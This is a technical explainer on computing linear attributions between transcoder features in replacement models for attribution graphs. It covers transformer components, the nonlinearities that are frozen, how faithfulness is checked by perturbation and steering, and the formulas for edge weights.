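# Computing linear attributions between features in replacement models

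## Transformers, transcoders and the nodes of an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model reached a particular output on a particular prompt. Its nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity, and the number on each edge is the amount that one piece contributed directly to another. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field of reverse engineering the computations inside trained neural networks. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and Ge, Zhu and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, developed early versions and tried them on GPT-2 Small. Anthropic's version followed in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues. Later that year, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues,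 2025) described an open-source library that implements Anthropic's version.

All of these methods do their calculations on a replacement model, a copy of the language model in which units that people can label replace the parts that are hardest to interpret. Identifying those parts requires a rough understanding of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models.

### The transformer as a running sum

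A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. This vector has hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, depending on the model. The layers then add further vectors to it, one after another. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers use to exchange information. A layer is said to "read" from the stream when it applies a matrix to it, and to "write" to the stream when it adds its result.

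Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. With $x^{\ell,t}$ for the stream entering layer $\ell$ at position $t$, the update runs

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t} = x^{\ell,t} + \sum_{h} \text{Attn}^{\ell,h}(x^{\ell,1},\dots,x^{\ell,t}), \qquad x^{\ell+1,t} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell,t}).$$

Both steps add to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the vector at any layer is exactly the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. A later component can cancel an earlier one's output only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

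The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by one matrix, passes each entry of the result through a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The entries between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as stream dimensions. The activation function makes an MLP hard to analyze. The effect of one part of the input on a neuron's output depends on the other parts, so no fixed number describes that effect.

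Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head does two separable jobs. Its query-key (QK) circuit compares the stream at the current position $i$ with the stream at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into an attention pattern, a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to 1. Its output-value (OV) circuit fixes what the head carries across:

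$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(x_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K\, x_j\right), \qquad \text{out}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

(The formula omits a constant scaling and the treatment of position.) If the weights $A_{ij}$ are held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the stream. All of the nonlinearity comes from computing the weights.

Before the stream enters an attention or MLP part, a normalization layer divides the vector by a measure of its size. This division is the only nonlinear operation in the layer, because the divisor depends on the vector; the rest folds into the neighbouring matrices. At the end of the model, the unembedding takes the dot product of the final stream with one vector per vocabulary token. These dot products are the logits, which a softmax converts into probabilities for the next token.

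### From neurons to sparse features

Neurons are hard to use as nodes in a graph of this computation because most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Neuron activations are also rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to say when a neuron is "on".

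The usual remedy is sparse dictionary learning, in which researchers train a second, much wider network on the model's activations and penalize it for using many units at once. This network often has 32 or more times as many units as its input has dimensions, and its units are the features. A good feature responds to one recognizable thing and is zero on almost all text. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and checking which output tokens it promotes.

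The best-known dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which takes in an activation vector and tries to reproduce that same vector. A transcoder has an identical shape but a different target. It takes in what the MLP takes in, and tries to predict what the MLP puts out. For an MLP input $x$ and true output $y$,

$$h = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad a = f(h), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

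Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is feature $i$'s encoder vector. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, gives the preactivation $h_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation $a_i$. The function $f$ keeps activations from going negative and sets most of them to zero. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, while JumpReLU zeroes everything up to a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.3 becomes 0 and 0.8 stays 0.8. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders with ReLU, minimizing $\|y - \hat{y}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations.

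The change of target matters a great deal for tracing circuits. An analyst can use the chain rule to measure how strongly an SAE feature before an MLP drives one after it, but the calculation passes through every neuron in between. The result therefore depends on the slope of each neuron's activation function, which changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give an example in which, on one input, a feature for Polish surnames is important for a feature after the MLP. That measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also have activated the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to.

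A transcoder replaces the MLP's entire input-output map, so no neurons remain on the path between an earlier feature and a later one. The earlier feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, and the later feature takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector. Only additions, attention heads and normalization lie between them. In one small test, transcoder features were also about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

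A transcoder also has a nonlinearity, but Ge and colleagues argue that this one is tolerable, unlike the MLP's, because it applies to sparse, interpretable units. Each feature becomes a node, so the nonlinear step from $h_i$ to $a_i$ happens inside a node, and the connections between nodes do not include it. The same would be true of neurons if they were the nodes, so the argument relies on features being easier to interpret than neurons.

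That premise looks weaker than it did in 2024. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoder features on Gemma 3 4B and found their strongest activations about equally interpretable. Neurons scored noticeably lower only when the activations were sampled from their whole range. Across 13 open-source transcoders, they also found that roughly half of the active features in late layers closely match a single neuron. Transcoders keep an advantage with narrow concepts. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

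### Transcoders that write to many layers

The transcoders so far are per-layer: one for each MLP, writing only where that MLP writes. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. Leaving out biases, the activations at layer $\ell$ and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output are

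$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

In this sum, features from all layers up to $\ell$ jointly reconstruct the MLP output at $\ell$, which makes the graphs shorter. If several MLPs in a row reinforce the same information, per-layer transcoders tend to need a near-copy of the feature at each layer and a chain of edges joining the copies, whereas a single cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain.

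A cross-layer transcoder for a model with L layers has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, so roughly nine times as many for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes around 210 hours on an H100 processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version takes around 3,844 hours. They think the result justifies the extra compute, but they also point out that the same tracing method works with per-layer transcoders. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

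### The local replacement model and its four kinds of node

The simplest replacement model swaps every MLP's output for its transcoder reconstruction, and it matches the original model only fairly well. When Ameisen and colleagues used the largest cross-layer transcoder they trained for their 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because they kept only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Small reconstruction errors at one layer change the input to the next, so the errors compound.

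The local replacement model is better for studying a single prompt. It keeps the transcoder features but adds the transcoder's error, $e = y - \hat{y}$, to each reconstruction at every layer and token position. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt, which makes the direct interactions between features linear. On this prompt, the local replacement model matches the original model's activations and logits exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way internally. The model is called "local" because its error vectors and attention patterns would be wrong on any other prompt.

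The nodes of the attribution graph come straight from this model, and there are four kinds.

| Node | What it stands for | Sends edges | Receives edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The embedding vector of one prompt token | Yes | No |
| Active feature | One transcoder feature at one token position where its activation is above zero | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP output, at one layer and position, that the transcoder failed to reconstruct | Yes | No |
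| Output logit | The logit of one candidate next token | No | Yes |

A feature active at two positions gives two nodes. Each edge runs from a lower layer to a higher one, and either stays at the same position or goes to a later one, because a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. With around a hundred features active at each position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so in practice people look at a heavily pruned graph.

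In the original model, the part of the MLP output that an error node represents depended on the residual stream below it. The local replacement model treats that part as a constant vector copied from the original run, so its causes can't be traced. A path followed backwards from the output therefore ends either at a prompt token, which gives a complete explanation, or at an error node, which nobody can interpret. Hanna and colleagues warn that when much of the flow through a graph starts at error nodes, the graph may be missing important mechanisms.

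### An example: completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues introduce their graphs with the 18-layer model and the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The organization is fictional, so the model cannot have memorized its acronym. The model continues the prompt with "DAG", a single token, and the graph traces back from that token's logit.

Three main paths lead to the logit for "DAG", one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". At the position of "Digital", for example, three active features respond to the word in different spellings and contexts. They have positive edges to features at the end of the prompt that promote saying a D in the right place. Those features have positive edges to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which in turn have positive edges to the logit. Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym, also contribute. The researchers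 simplified the graph by grouping similar features by hand into "supernodes".

The edge from a "Digital" feature to a "say D" feature means that attention heads carried the "Digital" feature's decoder vector from its position to the last one, where it aligned with the "say D" feature's encoder vector and raised that feature's preactivation by the stated amount, with no other feature in between. The word features also have edges directly to the logit, which represent influence that attention heads carry there without passing through further MLPs.

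"National" barely appears in the graph, although a person explaining the acronym would surely mention it. The researchers guess that the word matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns, which determine which tokens the heads attend to. The graph's edges can't show this effect because the local replacement model holds the attention patterns constant.

Not every prompt works as well as this example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models, and got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a clear graph describes the replacement model, so whether it also describes the original model has to be tested. Ameisen and colleagues tested the acronym graph by flipping the sign of each group of features in turn in the original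 model. As expected from the graph, suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group that promotes "DA". They kept the attention patterns fixed during these experiments as well, so the results support the paths in the graph but don't test the guess about "National".

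## Which nonlinearities are frozen, and what becomes exact

To trace effects on a prompt, researchers first run the original language model on it and store its attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs. They then freeze these values, treating them as constants while working backwards from a feature or logit to its causes. In code, they do this with a stop-gradient, which makes automatic differentiation treat a computed quantity as a constant.

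Freezing leaves every activation on the prompt unchanged, because each constant equals the value the model computed there. But it changes how later activations would respond to a change in earlier ones, and therefore how much of the output is attributed to each earlier component.

### Attention patterns

A change to one input vector can alter an attention head's output in two ways. It affects what the head carries from that position, via the OV circuit, and how much the head carries from every position, via the QK circuit.

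Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to one position and 0.1 to another, and write $M$ for the fixed matrix $W_O W_V$. Its output is

$$\text{out} = 0.9\,M x_1 + 0.1\,M x_2.$$

With frozen attention weights, adding a vector $v$ to $x_1$ adds exactly $0.9\,Mv$ to the output. In the original model, adding $v$ would also change the QK comparison at that position, so both attention weights would shift, and the term for $x_2$ would change even though $x_2$ had not. Freezing keeps the effect through OV and discards the effect through QK, so a graph can't show why a head attended where it did.

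Gradient × input, a common way of explaining a network's output, multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. For a purely linear function, the resulting attributions add up to the output, a property known as conservation. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that attention heads break conservation when gradients flow through the QK route. In the simplest case, the total attribution entering a head differs from the total leaving it by a term that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the vectors the head attends to. This covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the head computes the attention scores from those same vectors. Treating the attention weights as constants makes the two totals equal.

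### Normalization denominators

A standard normalization layer, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sqrt{\text{Var}[x] + \epsilon}},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is already a linear operation, so only the denominator needs freezing. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, which adapts the tracing method to image generators, make this explicit: their replacement model recomputes the mean but keeps the denominator at its stored value.

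With the denominator fixed at $\sigma$, the layer multiplies its input by a constant matrix,

$$y = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}}{H}\right)x,$$

where $H$ is the number of entries and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The details differ for models with other kinds of normalization, but the division always gets the same treatment.

### MLP outputs

Freezing an MLP's output stops the backward trace at that point, so no effect passes through the MLP's neurons. If the procedure ended there, every MLP output would be an unexplained constant. The transcoder supplies the explanation by splitting the output into parts:

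$$y = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b + e.$$

Here $d_i$ is feature $i$'s decoder vector, $b$ is the decoder bias and $e$ is the transcoder's error. The only operation remaining is addition.

When a backward trace reaches a feature, it records that feature's contribution and goes no further through it. To find out what activated the feature, researchers start another trace from the feature's preactivation.

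### The one nonlinearity that remains

After these changes, the local replacement model's only nonlinearity is the activation function inside each feature. The preactivation of a target feature $t$ is a sum of separate contributions from its sources:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}.$$

For a source feature, $A_{s \to t}$ is its activation multiplied by a number that stays fixed for the prompt, so doubling the activation doubles the contribution. The term $b_t$ collects the biases, which don't depend on any source. Ameisen and colleagues omit it and write the preactivation as the sum of the incoming edges, while Mazur and colleagues subtract it explicitly.

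The feature's activation $a_t$ doesn't split up in the same way. Suppose three sources contribute 0.9, 0.4 and −0.6 to a feature with a threshold of 0.5. Its preactivation is 0.7, which is above the threshold, so its activation is also 0.7. Without the second source, the preactivation would be 0.3 and the activation would be zero, so removing a contribution of 0.4 lowers the activation by 0.7. Decomposing the preactivation avoids this problem. Mazur and colleagues point out that it also works for a feature that stayed inactive, because it shows which sources lowered the preactivation.

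The threshold also limits the linearity to single steps. Ge and colleagues state that one active feature affects the next linearly when attention scores are fixed, but that an effect through intermediate features may be nonlinear because those features can switch on or off.

### Freezing is a choice of decomposition

A frozen attribution differs from an ordinary derivative, which is the rate at which the target would change if the source changed slightly. For example, suppose a simplified normalization layer divides a vector by its length, without subtracting a mean. It maps $x = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, to $(0.6, 0.8)$. How much did each entry of $x$ contribute to the first output, 0.6?

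With the denominator frozen at 5, the first output is $x_1/5$. The entry 3 contributes 0.6 and the entry 4 contributes 0, so the contributions sum to the correct output of 0.6.

With the denominator live, the length $r = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$ changes along with both entries, and the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac{1}{r} - \frac{x_1^2}{r^3} = 0.128, \qquad \frac{\partial y_1}{\partial x_2} = -\frac{x_1 x_2}{r^3} = -0.096.$$

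Multiplying each derivative by its input gives 0.384 for the entry 3 and −0.384 for the entry 4. These add up to zero, although the output is 0.6.

Multiplying $x$ by any positive number multiplies its length by the same number, so the normalized output stays the same. For example, the vectors $(3, 4)$ and $(6, 8)$ both give $(0.6, 0.8)$. The sum of gradient × input measures how fast the output changes as the whole vector is scaled up, so for a normalization layer it is zero.

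Neither set of numbers is mistaken, but they answer different questions. The table adds what happens if each entry is actually set to zero.

| Entry of $x$ | Frozen contribution | Live gradient × input | Drop in the first output when the entry becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

The entry 4 affects the first output only by making the vector longer. Without it, the vector would be $(3, 0)$ and the first output would rise to 1. The frozen decomposition attributes none of this effect to the 4, whereas the live gradient predicts it fairly well. The live gradient is also more accurate for small changes. If 3 becomes 3.03, the first output rises to about 0.6038, as the live gradient predicts. The frozen version predicts 0.606, which overstates the change by more than half.

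Ali and colleagues proved the general result for LayerNorm. The total score after passing backwards through a live LayerNorm equals the total before it multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}.$$

If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, about one hundred-thousandth of the total attribution remains. A method whose attributions must account for the whole output can't propagate them through many such layers.

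The matrix of live derivatives shows where the loss comes from. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, a 2019 paper on how gradients pass through this layer, gives the matrix as

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(I - \frac{yy^{T}}{H} - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{T}}{H}\right).$$

Freezing keeps the $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^T$ term, which comes from subtracting the mean, but removes the $yy^T$ term, which comes from the denominator. The $yy^T$ term cancels the part of any change that points along $y$.

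The difference between the live and frozen calculations therefore depends on the direction of the source. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, observes that two vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular unless something correlates them. A single component's small contribution will usually be nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so the two calculations will nearly agree. They differ most for a source that makes up much of the stream, and for the stream as a whole the live gradient gives an effect of zero.

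Nanda considers it principled to treat the denominator as a constant if the model doesn't use normalization as a meaningful step in its computation, and "pretty broken" if it does. He leaves open which is true of real models. If a model sometimes suppresses a signal by making the rest of the stream larger, an attribution graph that freezes the denominator will miss the suppression, just as the frozen column of the table misses the influence of the entry 4.

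Some evidence suggests that freezing produces useful explanations as well as attributions that add up. Ali and colleagues tested their version on transformers for text, images and molecules by adding or removing inputs in order of their scores and tracking how the model's behavior changed. It beat the existing methods they compared it with on most tasks. Those models contained no transcoders, so the result supports freezing attention and normalization but is not evidence about how to treat MLPs.

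### Methods that leave the nonlinearities live

Other ways of finding circuits do use ordinary gradients, and they aim at a different quantity. Their starting point is activation patching, an experiment on two prompts that differ in one detail. Researchers run the model on one prompt, replace a single internal activation with its value from the other, and measure how the output changes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", with the difference between the log probabilities of "are" and "is" as the measurement. For a measurement $m$ and an activation $a$, the effect is

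$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

This is the result of a real intervention, with every nonlinearity in the model free to respond. It requires a separate run for each activation, which becomes very expensive when there are thousands of them. Attribution patching replaces the experiment with an estimate:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

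The estimate uses the slope at the original activation as if it were constant all the way to the new one. Estimating the effect of every activation takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda calculates that this requires roughly 30,000 times less computation than actually patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

The assumption of a constant slope sometimes fails. When Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on GPT-2 Small, they were good for the outputs of individual heads and most layers, but poor for the first MLP and for whole residual streams. He had expected the estimates to be almost perfect for patches to the stream near the final layer, since little computation remains there, but LayerNorm made them inaccurate. Saturation also causes errors, because the softmax is almost flat when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1.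 The gradient then predicts little change even where a large patch would change the weight a lot.

Marks and colleagues found similar limits with sparse autoencoder features. The estimates were accurate for most nodes, but too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream. They improved the estimates by averaging the gradient at ten points between the two activations, a technique called integrated gradients. This takes more computation and is still an approximation.

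Frozen attributions avoid these errors because, within the local replacement model, a target's preactivation depends linearly on the source. Hanna and Ameisen describe the resulting direct effects as exact, conditional on the attention patterns and normalization denominators. Attribution patching estimates how a change would affect the original model through every available route, while a frozen attribution gives the exact effect through one kind of route in a modified model. Making the change in the original model can show that an attribution patching estimate is wrong, but a frozen attribution is correct by construction as a term in its sum, so its exactness is not evidence about the original model.

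### What "exact" covers

Apart from rounding error, the local replacement model exactly reproduces the original model's activations and logits on the prompt, and the edges into a feature, plus the constant from the biases, add up exactly to its preactivation. This sum holds only while all the edges are present, and Mazur and colleagues use the shortfall after pruning to measure how complete a pruned graph is.

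Both properties would hold even if the transcoder's features were poor or the model didn't compute with them. If a transcoder had no features at all, its error would be the entire MLP output apart from a constant, and adding this error back would reproduce the original model exactly. The edges would still add up to every logit, but they would all come from token embeddings and uninterpretable error nodes.

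Ameisen and colleagues liken the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. The comparison is slightly generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point. Freezing the denominator changes the slope, as the example with $(3, 4)$ showed, and replacing an MLP with a transcoder can change it too. The local replacement model therefore agrees with the original model when nothing changes, but may respond differently to even a tiny change.

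### Comparing the two models after a perturbation

Ameisen and colleagues measured this difference on their 18-layer model. They perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way at one token position, either by changing an upstream feature or by adding a vector to the residual stream. The vector was either a feature's encoder vector or a random direction. They then subtracted the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones to get each model's response at every later layer.

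One layer after the disturbance, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized mean squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares only directions (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular), while the squared error also counts differences in size. In the more detailed results for the largest transcoder, the similarity one layer on was around 0.6 to 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The directions diverged gradually, but the sizes diverged so much that the researchers call the effect catastrophic, and it was worse for larger transcoders.

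If the normalization divides the squared error by the squared size of the original response, the first layer's similarity of 0.8 implies an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, even with the best possible scaling. The first layer's error of about 0.4 is only slightly higher. On this reading, most of the initial disagreement is in direction, and errors in size build up in later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalization denominators is one reason for the errors in size. In the original model, a disturbance that lengthens the residual stream vector also increases the number that the next layer divides by, which limits the response. In the local replacement model, that number stays fixed. If a disturbance turns $(3, 4)$ into $(6, 8)$, the original layer still outputs $(0.6, 0.8)$, but the frozen layer outputs $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the excess passes on to later layers.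 This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it, because the transcoders also respond differently from the MLPs they replace. The researchers froze attention patterns in both models, so these can't be the cause, and the figures leave out any disagreement that changes in attention would have added.

Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar directions. Their squared error was lower one layer after the disturbance, but it grew slightly faster over several layers in the largest per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues think cross-layer transcoders may benefit here from shorter paths through the replacement model.

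### Why steering confirms direct edges almost automatically

These results seem to conflict with the many steering experiments in which suppressing a feature had the effect the graph predicted. This may be partly because it is very hard to refute a direct edge with such an experiment.

In a typical experiment, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers and change a feature's activation. They compute the altered MLP outputs for those layers once, at the start, and hold them fixed. Within the range, the only change comes from the feature's own decoder vectors, and it travels to later features through residual connections and frozen attention heads. An edge weight measures the effect of the same decoder vectors along the same routes, so the experiment largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. The researchers describe direct interactions as "nearly forced to be confirmed",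 and they consider confirmation guaranteed when the range of altered layers ends where the target feature reads the residual stream.

The test becomes informative after the first step. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a token. If researchers suppress A, B weakens almost automatically. Whether C and the token also weaken depends on how the original model's MLPs respond to the change, and the graph's edges could misrepresent that response.

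In the acronym example, suppressing the "Digital" features weakens the "say D" features, but this is weak evidence because the graph has direct edges between the two groups. The suppression also weakens the later group that promotes "DA", which is stronger evidence to the extent that the effect had to pass through the features in between.

An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows how much can depend on these later steps. They studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". They found features for the planned word in Qwen-3 models. Zeroing these features made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models much better at it. They then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that only direct effects could reach the output. Zeroing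 the features now did less harm, and multiplying them hurt as often as it helped. Direct effects therefore could not account for the planning features' influence, much of which probably ran through other features that promote "a" or "an".

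## The formula for an edge weight

For an edge that starts at a feature, Ameisen and colleagues define the edge weight, the source's contribution to the target's preactivation, as a product of two numbers:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation on the prompt, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of this activation adds to the target's preactivation. If the source's activation is 2 and each unit adds 2.25, the edge weight is 4.5. With all the nonlinearities frozen, $w_{s \to t}$ equals the derivative of the target's preactivation with respect to the source's activation.

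Its value differs between prompts because it includes the prompt's attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues call it a "virtual weight", as does *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which applies the method to a model that takes both images and text. The name can mislead because researchers also use it for a connection between two features that stays the same on every prompt.

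### From the decoder vector to the encoder vector

With a per-layer transcoder, the source's decoder vector $d_s$ travels through residual connections and frozen attention heads to the target's encoder vector $g_t$. The frozen Jacobian $J_{s \to t}$, a square matrix as wide as the stream, represents the whole journey as one multiplication. The vector arrives as $J_{s \to t}\,d_s$, and its dot product with $g_t$ is

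$$w_{s \to t} = g_t^{T}\, J_{s \to t}\, d_s.$$

The Jacobian depends only on where the vector starts and where it ends. Two features at the same layer and position therefore share a Jacobian to a given target, and their edges differ only because their decoder vectors and activations differ.

Ameisen and colleagues write the product in the opposite order, with the decoder vector on the left. Their Jacobian runs backwards from the target to the source, so it is the transpose of the one used here. Both products give the same edge weight, because transposing a single number doesn't change it.

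If the source and target are at the same position and nothing but a residual connection lies between them, the Jacobian is the identity matrix. The edge weight is then just

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot g_t).$$

*Circuit Insights* (2025) starts from this simpler formula and points out that it separates the part that depends on the input, $a_s$, from a dot product that is fixed once the transcoders are trained. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for image models. However, the simpler formula leaves out everything that travels through attention heads, so it can't describe an edge between two token positions. It can also give the wrong sign for an edge within one position, as the worked example below shows. *Circuit Insights* later gives a version with a Jacobian.

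### Source features that write to several layers

Each of a cross-layer feature's decoder vectors enters the stream at a different depth and needs its own Jacobian to reach the target. The edge weight adds up the results:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} g_t^{T}\, J_{(\ell,\,c_s) \to (\ell_t,\,c_t)}\, d_s^{\,\ell}.$$

In this formula, $\ell_s$ and $c_s$ are the source's layer and position, $\ell_t$ and $c_t$ are the target's, and $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector for layer $\ell$.

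The sum stops at layer $\ell_t - 1$ because the target reads the input of the MLP in layer $\ell_t$, so anything the source adds to that MLP's output cannot affect the target. For example, if the source is in layer 3 and the target is in layer 6, the sum has three terms, one for each of the decoder vectors that write to layers 3, 4 and 5. The layer 3 vector can pass through the attention heads of layers 4, 5 and 6 on its way to the target, but the layer 5 vector can pass only through those of layer 6.

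The graph shows only the total. If the three terms were 2, −0.5 and 1, the edge weight would be 2.5, and the graph would not show that one of the source's writes had partly offset the other two.

### Embeddings, errors and logits

The other edges use the same formula with different vectors at the ends. Ameisen and colleagues give each node an output vector if it can be a source and an input vector if it can be a target. Hanna and Ameisen specify the vectors as follows.

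| Node | Vector it contributes as a source | Where that vector enters the stream | Vector that reads the stream when the node is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | The embedding | Before the first layer | None |
| Feature | Its activation times its decoder vector | At the output of its layer's MLP | Its encoder vector |
| Error | The error vector | At the output of the MLP it corrects | None |
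| Output logit | None | Nowhere | The token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector |

Embeddings and errors have no separate activation, because their vectors already have the size they had on the prompt. For a token embedding $x_s$ and an error vector $\varepsilon_s$, the edge weights into a feature are

$$A_{s \to t} = g_t^{T} J_{s \to t}\, x_s \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_{s \to t} = g_t^{T} J_{s \to t}\, \varepsilon_s.$$

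The formulas for edges from embeddings and error nodes don't need a sum over layers, even with a cross-layer transcoder, because an embedding enters the residual stream once and each MLP output has its own error node.

For an edge into a logit, the token's unembedding vector minus the mean unembedding vector over the vocabulary replaces $g_t$, and the Jacobian ends at the final residual stream. By that point every MLP has written its output, so a cross-layer source contributes through all of its decoder vectors, including the one for the last layer. Together with the biases, the edges add up to the token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. Subtracting the mean removes any shift shared by all the logits, which has no effect on the model's probabilities.

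### The Jacobian as a sum over paths

The Jacobian summarizes every route that a vector can take between two places without passing through an MLP. Ameisen and colleagues make this explicit by expanding it into a sum over paths. A path from layer $\ell$ to layer $\ell_t$ has $\ell_t - \ell$ steps, one for each attention layer on the way, and there are two kinds of step:

- In a residual step, the vector stays at the same position and doesn't change, so the step's matrix is the identity $I$.
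- In an attention step, head $h$ carries the vector from position $i$ to position $j$. The step's matrix is $\alpha^{h}_{ji}\,W_O^{h}W_V^{h}$, the frozen attention weight times the head's OV matrix. (The attention weight is written $\alpha$ here, to keep $A$ for edges.)

The matrix for a whole path $p$ is the product of its steps, with the first step on the right, and the Jacobian is the sum over all paths with the correct start and end:

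$$J_{s \to t} = \sum_{p} \pi_p, \qquad \pi_p = \pi_n \cdots \pi_2\,\pi_1, \qquad n = \ell_t - \ell.$$

For a simple case, suppose there is only one position, with one head in each of two attention layers. Write $P$ for the first head's matrix and $Q$ for the second's, with the attention weights included. Each layer adds its head's output to the existing stream, so the Jacobian is

$$J = (I + Q)(I + P) = I + P + Q + QP.$$

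Each of the four terms corresponds to one path the vector can take. It can bypass both heads, pass through either one alone, or pass through both in turn. Even with a single position, attention contributes to three of the four terms, because a head can attend to its own position.

If the source and target are at different positions, residual steps alone can't connect them, so at least one attention head must move the vector. In an ordinary language model, heads carry information only forwards through the text. This restriction comes from the attention pattern, not the edge formula. Gemma 3 4B, which Yang and colleagues studied, lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, so an edge can run from a later image token to an earlier one. In the image generator studied by Mazur and colleagues, text and image tokens share attention layers, so a single attention step can carry a text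 feature's decoder vector to a patch of the image.

Ameisen and colleagues write the path formula without a separate symbol for normalization. Each attention step should also include the frozen normalization layer in front of that head. If the target's encoder takes a normalized vector as input, another normalization follows the last step.

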